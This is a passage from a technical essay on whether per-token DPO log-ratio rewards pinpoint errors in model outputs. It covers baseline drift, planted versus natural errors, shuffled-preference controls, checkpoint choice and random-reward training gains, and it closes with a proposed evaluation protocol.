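Gao and colleagues recorded the average log ratio per token in solutions sampled during reinforcement learning with IPVRM, their log-ratio model trained at every token. The average was negative for all four base models, between −0.02 and −0.20. Mistakes in the solutions account for part of this, since fewer than half of them were right.

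Even the small end of that range can make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose β is 0.05 and ordinary tokens have an average log ratio of −0.02, so their average reward is −0.001. The rewards in a sound step of 200 tokens then sum to −0.20. Those in a faulty step of 40 tokens, one of which has a log ratio of −2, sum to −0.14. The logistic function turns these sums into scores of 0.450 for the sound step and 0.465 for the faulty one. A threshold of 0.5 flags both steps, while a threshold of 0.46 flags only the sound one.

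The remedy is to add back β times the divergence at each position, which can be calculated from the two models' output probabilities. In the Canberra example, this adds 0.12 to each reward and gives +0.50 and −0.50, which are the final rewards of 1 and 0 minus their plain average of 0.5. In the two-step example, the sound step would move to about zero and the faulty one to about −0.10. The correction doesn't help much with habitual mistakes. If the reference model is right only one time in ten, the wrong token moves from −0.16 to −0.10.

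Standardizing the rewards within a response, as the Q-RM researchers did for their coloured examples, hides the sinking baseline but doesn't correct it. Suppose a correct ten-token response has nine rewards of 0 and one of −0.1, and a flawed one has nine rewards of 0 and one of −1. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the lowest token in each response has a reward of −3. The colouring would then mark that token in the correct response as strongly as the real error in the flawed one. Standardizing keeps the tokens in the same order, so it can't change an AUROC calculated within one response, but it can change one pooled across responses.

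Gao and colleagues also standardized rewards across the sampled solutions to each problem before using them in reinforcement learning. Their training runs therefore had a different zero point from their ProcessBench test, so a result from one is weak evidence about the threshold in the other.

### Planted errors and surprise

A planted error is usually an improbable word, so a score that rises for improbable words will find it. Researchers still have good reasons to plant errors, since each one comes with an exact label. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, notes that natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate.

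In principle, the log ratio removes surprise by dividing by the reference model's probability. This works only if training leaves the probabilities of unlikely words unchanged. Suppose DPO taught a model nothing about truth and only made it more confident, by raising every probability to the power 1.2 and rescaling. A word with a 99.9% chance would hardly change. The only alternative, with a 0.1% chance, would fall to 0.025%, for a log ratio of −1.4. The model would appear to have detected an error in any sentence where someone had inserted the alternative.

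The simplest remedy is to score the same tokens by the reference model's log probability. In the example above, that baseline would tie with the log ratio at each position, which would expose the problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses the negative log probability a model gives its own token and the entropy of its next-token distribution as baselines of this kind. The trained model's probability is a poor substitute for the reference model's, because the two may rank text in nearly the same way. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed DPO training on pairs of chat responses and found that it rarely changed which response the model ranked higher, even as the loss fell.

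A stricter test pairs each planted error with a harmless edit, such as a rare but accurate synonym, that is equally improbable under the reference model. A reward that depends only on how improbable the text is will score the two alike.

#### Training on shuffled preferences

Even a reward that beats the surprise baseline may do so because of some side effect of DPO training and not because of the judges' preferences. To test this, a researcher can train a control model on the same pairs with the same settings, but swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes a similar control for a different training method, meant to apply the same optimization pressure to data with almost no information in the labels.

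Even random preferences can change a model in consistent ways. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports forty control runs that randomly reassigned preference weights among responses to the same prompt. Compared with equal weighting, all forty made human-written responses less probable under the model. Real preferences lowered this probability no more than any of the random assignments did, but they improved the model's ability to separate good responses from bad ones more than every random assignment did. Without the controls, a reader might have attributed the drop in probability to human preferences.

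A plain shuffle also destroys the link between preferences and formatting, so it can't show whether a reward follows correctness or line breaks. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter control for data in which each example records a choice between two words. It changes half of the choices but keeps the number of times each word wins. For DPO, a researcher could choose which half of the pairs to swap so that the preferred responses keep their original surplus of line breaks. If a model trained on the swapped pairs rewarded line breaks as strongly as the real model does, formatting would explain the reward they receive.

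#### Planted and natural errors

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish natural errors, synthetic errors, and a middle category in which researchers set up conditions that make a model err. In one dataset, for example, the model has to answer questions without the passage it needs, so it makes its own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov warn that scores on synthetic errors may reflect how researchers made the errors and may not carry over to natural ones.

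Researchers can measure how closely planted errors resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 multiplication solutions in which a model had made a mistake, cut each off just before the mistake, and drew 10,000 planted errors at that point. The planted errors included nearly all of the model's own mistakes. The planted salary of "250k" would probably fail this check.

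Some detectors trained on planted errors do transfer to genuine ones. *HalluPeer* trained detectors only on planted errors in scientific peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector found all 20 but had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If the hallucinations were in 20 separate reviews, that is about 250 false alarms, so most of its alarms were false.

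### Labels that ask a different question

An annotator marks a wrong step even when the solution can still recover, in which case the expected reward may hardly change. Gao and colleagues observe that the chance of success from a given point depends on the model that continues from there. A ProcessBench label doesn't change with the model, but the theoretical reward does. For example, with β = 1, a strong reference model might succeed 95% of the time from just before a wrong step and 90% of the time from just after it, so the step's reward would be −0.03. For a weak reference model whose chances fell from 50% to 5%, the same step's reward would be −0.54. A benchmark that counts the strong model's small drop as a failure penalizes the model for being able to recover from the error.

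To separate whether a step is wrong from whether it makes a correct answer less likely, a researcher can cut a solution before and after the marked step and have the reference model finish it thirty times from each point. The difference in success rates shows how much the step changed that model's chance of success. With thirty attempts per point, a drop of 30 percentage points would be clear in a single solution, while smaller drops would show up only in averages over many. A reward that tracks these drops but misses wrong steps is working as the theory predicts, though it may still be a poor error detector.

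Spans raise a similar problem, because annotators mark whole phrases while the theory predicts a dip in reward at the token where the text commits to the error. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

They also analysed 154 English examples that several people had each marked. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing annotations, one annotator's spans fitted inside the other's. When they scored each annotator against the majority of the rest, the average F1 was 0.288 if span boundaries had to match exactly and 0.653 if every shared character counted. A DPO reward with an exact-match F1 of 0.29 on this set would therefore score about as well as the average annotator.

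Their own metric, Span Coverage F1, counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked one, and a marked span as found if it contains a prediction. This suits a reward that dips at one token. A scorer that flags only the first token of a seven-token span gets a Span Coverage F1 of 1, though it covers 1/7 of the span.

A high Span Coverage F1 is easy to get, though. Belikova and Rykov got a perfect score by flagging a single character inside each marked span, which covered 3.1% of the marked text. They recommend reporting the metric with a measure of overlap. For DPO rewards, a separate score for the first token would also help, because Span Coverage F1 gives the same credit for a dip at a span's last token as for one at its first. It gives no credit for a dip just before the span, which the theory predicts if an earlier word such as "harbour" has already determined the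 answer.

### The checkpoint decides which tokens stand out

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with plain DPO on 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback and measured token rewards on the same 200 responses at each of 15 checkpoints. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth by reward early in training were also in the top fifth at the end. Chance alone would give 20%, so the early rewards partly predicted the final ones.

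The Se-DPO paper reports a lower overlap, 33.6%, from a separate experiment. That figure describes the token weights that Se-DPO learned, so it isn't evidence about plain DPO rewards.

Zhao and colleagues infer from the gradual settling of the rewards that the bad highlights in earlier studies came from early training. This may be right, but they ranked tokens by the absolute value of the reward and had no error labels, so they could show that the highlighted tokens change but not whether the later ones are closer to the errors. The end of training is also an arbitrary point, since *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that DPO usually stops far from the theoretical optimum that the token-reward equation assumes.

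A researcher who tries several checkpoints and reports the one that scores best on the error labels will overstate the result. The researcher should choose the checkpoint using separate data or a rule set beforehand. Averaging each token's reward over several late checkpoints would be better still, because it would leave a stable dip at a single token intact. Averaging over the tokens within a step would cancel some of the noise, since Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the noise at neighbouring tokens, but it would also dilute such a dip.

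### Gains from training are weak evidence

A model can improve even when its rewards contain no information about correctness, so improvement after training doesn't show that the rewards fall on the right tokens.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for right answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

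Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. On newly made arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones gave small and unstable gains at best. But memorization can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues also used newly generated problems, and some OLMo-2 models improved on them with random rewards. In one experiment they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. They conclude that random training can bring out abilities that a model already has but doesn't reliably use.

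Poor training results don't show that the rewards fail to locate errors, either. In the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, DPO-RM rewards lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy from 14.5% to 14.0%. But the two runs were almost level on MATH-500, at 38.4% and 38.3%, and most of the gap came from a set of competition problems, where accuracy fell from 12.5% to 11.1%. Gao and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so chance could account for a difference this small. Rewards that locate errors could also fail to help if the final answers alone were enough to train the model, or if the rewards were on the wrong scale.

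The training method also makes it harder to tell whether the rewards locate errors. Gao and colleagues credited each token with its own standardized reward plus a weighted sum of the rewards after it. A penalty several tokens after an error would still count against the error, so it could train the model nearly as well as a penalty on the error itself. IPVRM rewards raised the same model's accuracy from 14.5% to 16.3%, although in their own check the reward of a single token had almost no correlation with the outcome.

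A training experiment could test whether the placement of token rewards matters by including a run that shuffles them randomly within each response, which keeps each response's total the same. If the model improved as much with the shuffled rewards as with the originals, their placement would not have mattered.

### A proposed test

None of the studies discussed so far combines these remedies. The protocol below is a proposal based on the faults above, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

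RAGTruth supplies natural errors. In it, Snel and Oh counted 1,026 answers by Mistral-7B-Instruct with at least one marked span and 1,012 with none. Mistral-7B-Instruct should be the reference model, so that the errors are its own. The DPO training data would be several thousand pairs of its answers to other prompts of the same kinds, each pair with one judgment of which answer the source supports better. Answers to the test prompts must stay out of training. A fifth of the labelled RAGTruth answers would be used to choose thresholds and checkpoints, and the rest to compute the final scores.

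The planted test would use two edited copies of each error-free answer, one with a false word and one with a harmless word at the same place. The two words should be about equally probable under the reference model. Both would follow the same text, so position couldn't affect the comparison.

Math needs a separate set because a program can check final answers. People would mark the first wrong step in 300 of the reference model's own flawed solutions. The model would then complete each solution 30 times starting before that step and 30 times starting after it.

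**Baselines and controls.** Each of these scorers would rate the same tokens as the DPO reward.

| Scorer | What a tie with the DPO reward would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reference model's log probability | The reward reflects surprise |
| Reference model's entropy | The reward picks out uncertain positions |
| Trained model's log probability | Comparison with the reference model adds nothing |
| Log ratio after training on shuffled preferences | The judges' verdicts didn't teach the model where errors are |
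| Log ratio after a shuffle that preserves formatting | The reward follows formatting |
| Rule that flags content words missing from the source | Simple word matching is enough |

If researchers train a classifier on the rewards, they should train an identical one on each baseline. Mao and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who asked whether such a classifier reveals information already in the model or learns the task from its labels. If the classifier did equally well with rewards from the shuffled model, it would have learned the task from the labels.

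The main score would be the AUROC for the first token of the first marked span, calculated within each answer and then averaged across answers. Rewards would be corrected for the sinking baseline but not standardized. Additional scores would be Span Coverage F1, character overlap and the share of error-free answers with at least one flag. The planted test would measure how often the false word scores lower than the harmless one, where chance is 50%.

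AUROC would be an unfair measure of a language model that only marks spans because, as Min and colleagues point out, such a detector scores every token 0 or 1. If it flags 60% of wrong tokens and 4% of correct ones, its AUROC is 0.78. F1 is the better metric for comparing it with detectors that give graded scores.

**Sample size.** About 820 flawed answers would remain for the final test. Each would be scored by the share of its correct tokens that score higher than the wrong one. If the average share is 0.8, the standard deviation is at most 0.4, so the 95% margin of error is at most about 0.03. A lead of 0.05 over the surprise baseline would then be detectable, but 0.02 might not be. The planted test would have about 1,000 pairs and a margin of about three percentage points. Training three times each on the real and the shuffled preferences, with different random seeds, would show whether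 the results depend on the seed.

The researchers should write down what would count as success before they look at the test labels. A reasonable standard is that the DPO reward beats both the reference model's log probability and the shuffled model on natural errors, by more than the margin of error, in all three runs. Beating them only on planted errors would show that preference training teaches something about false words, but not that the reward finds the mistakes a model makes by itself.
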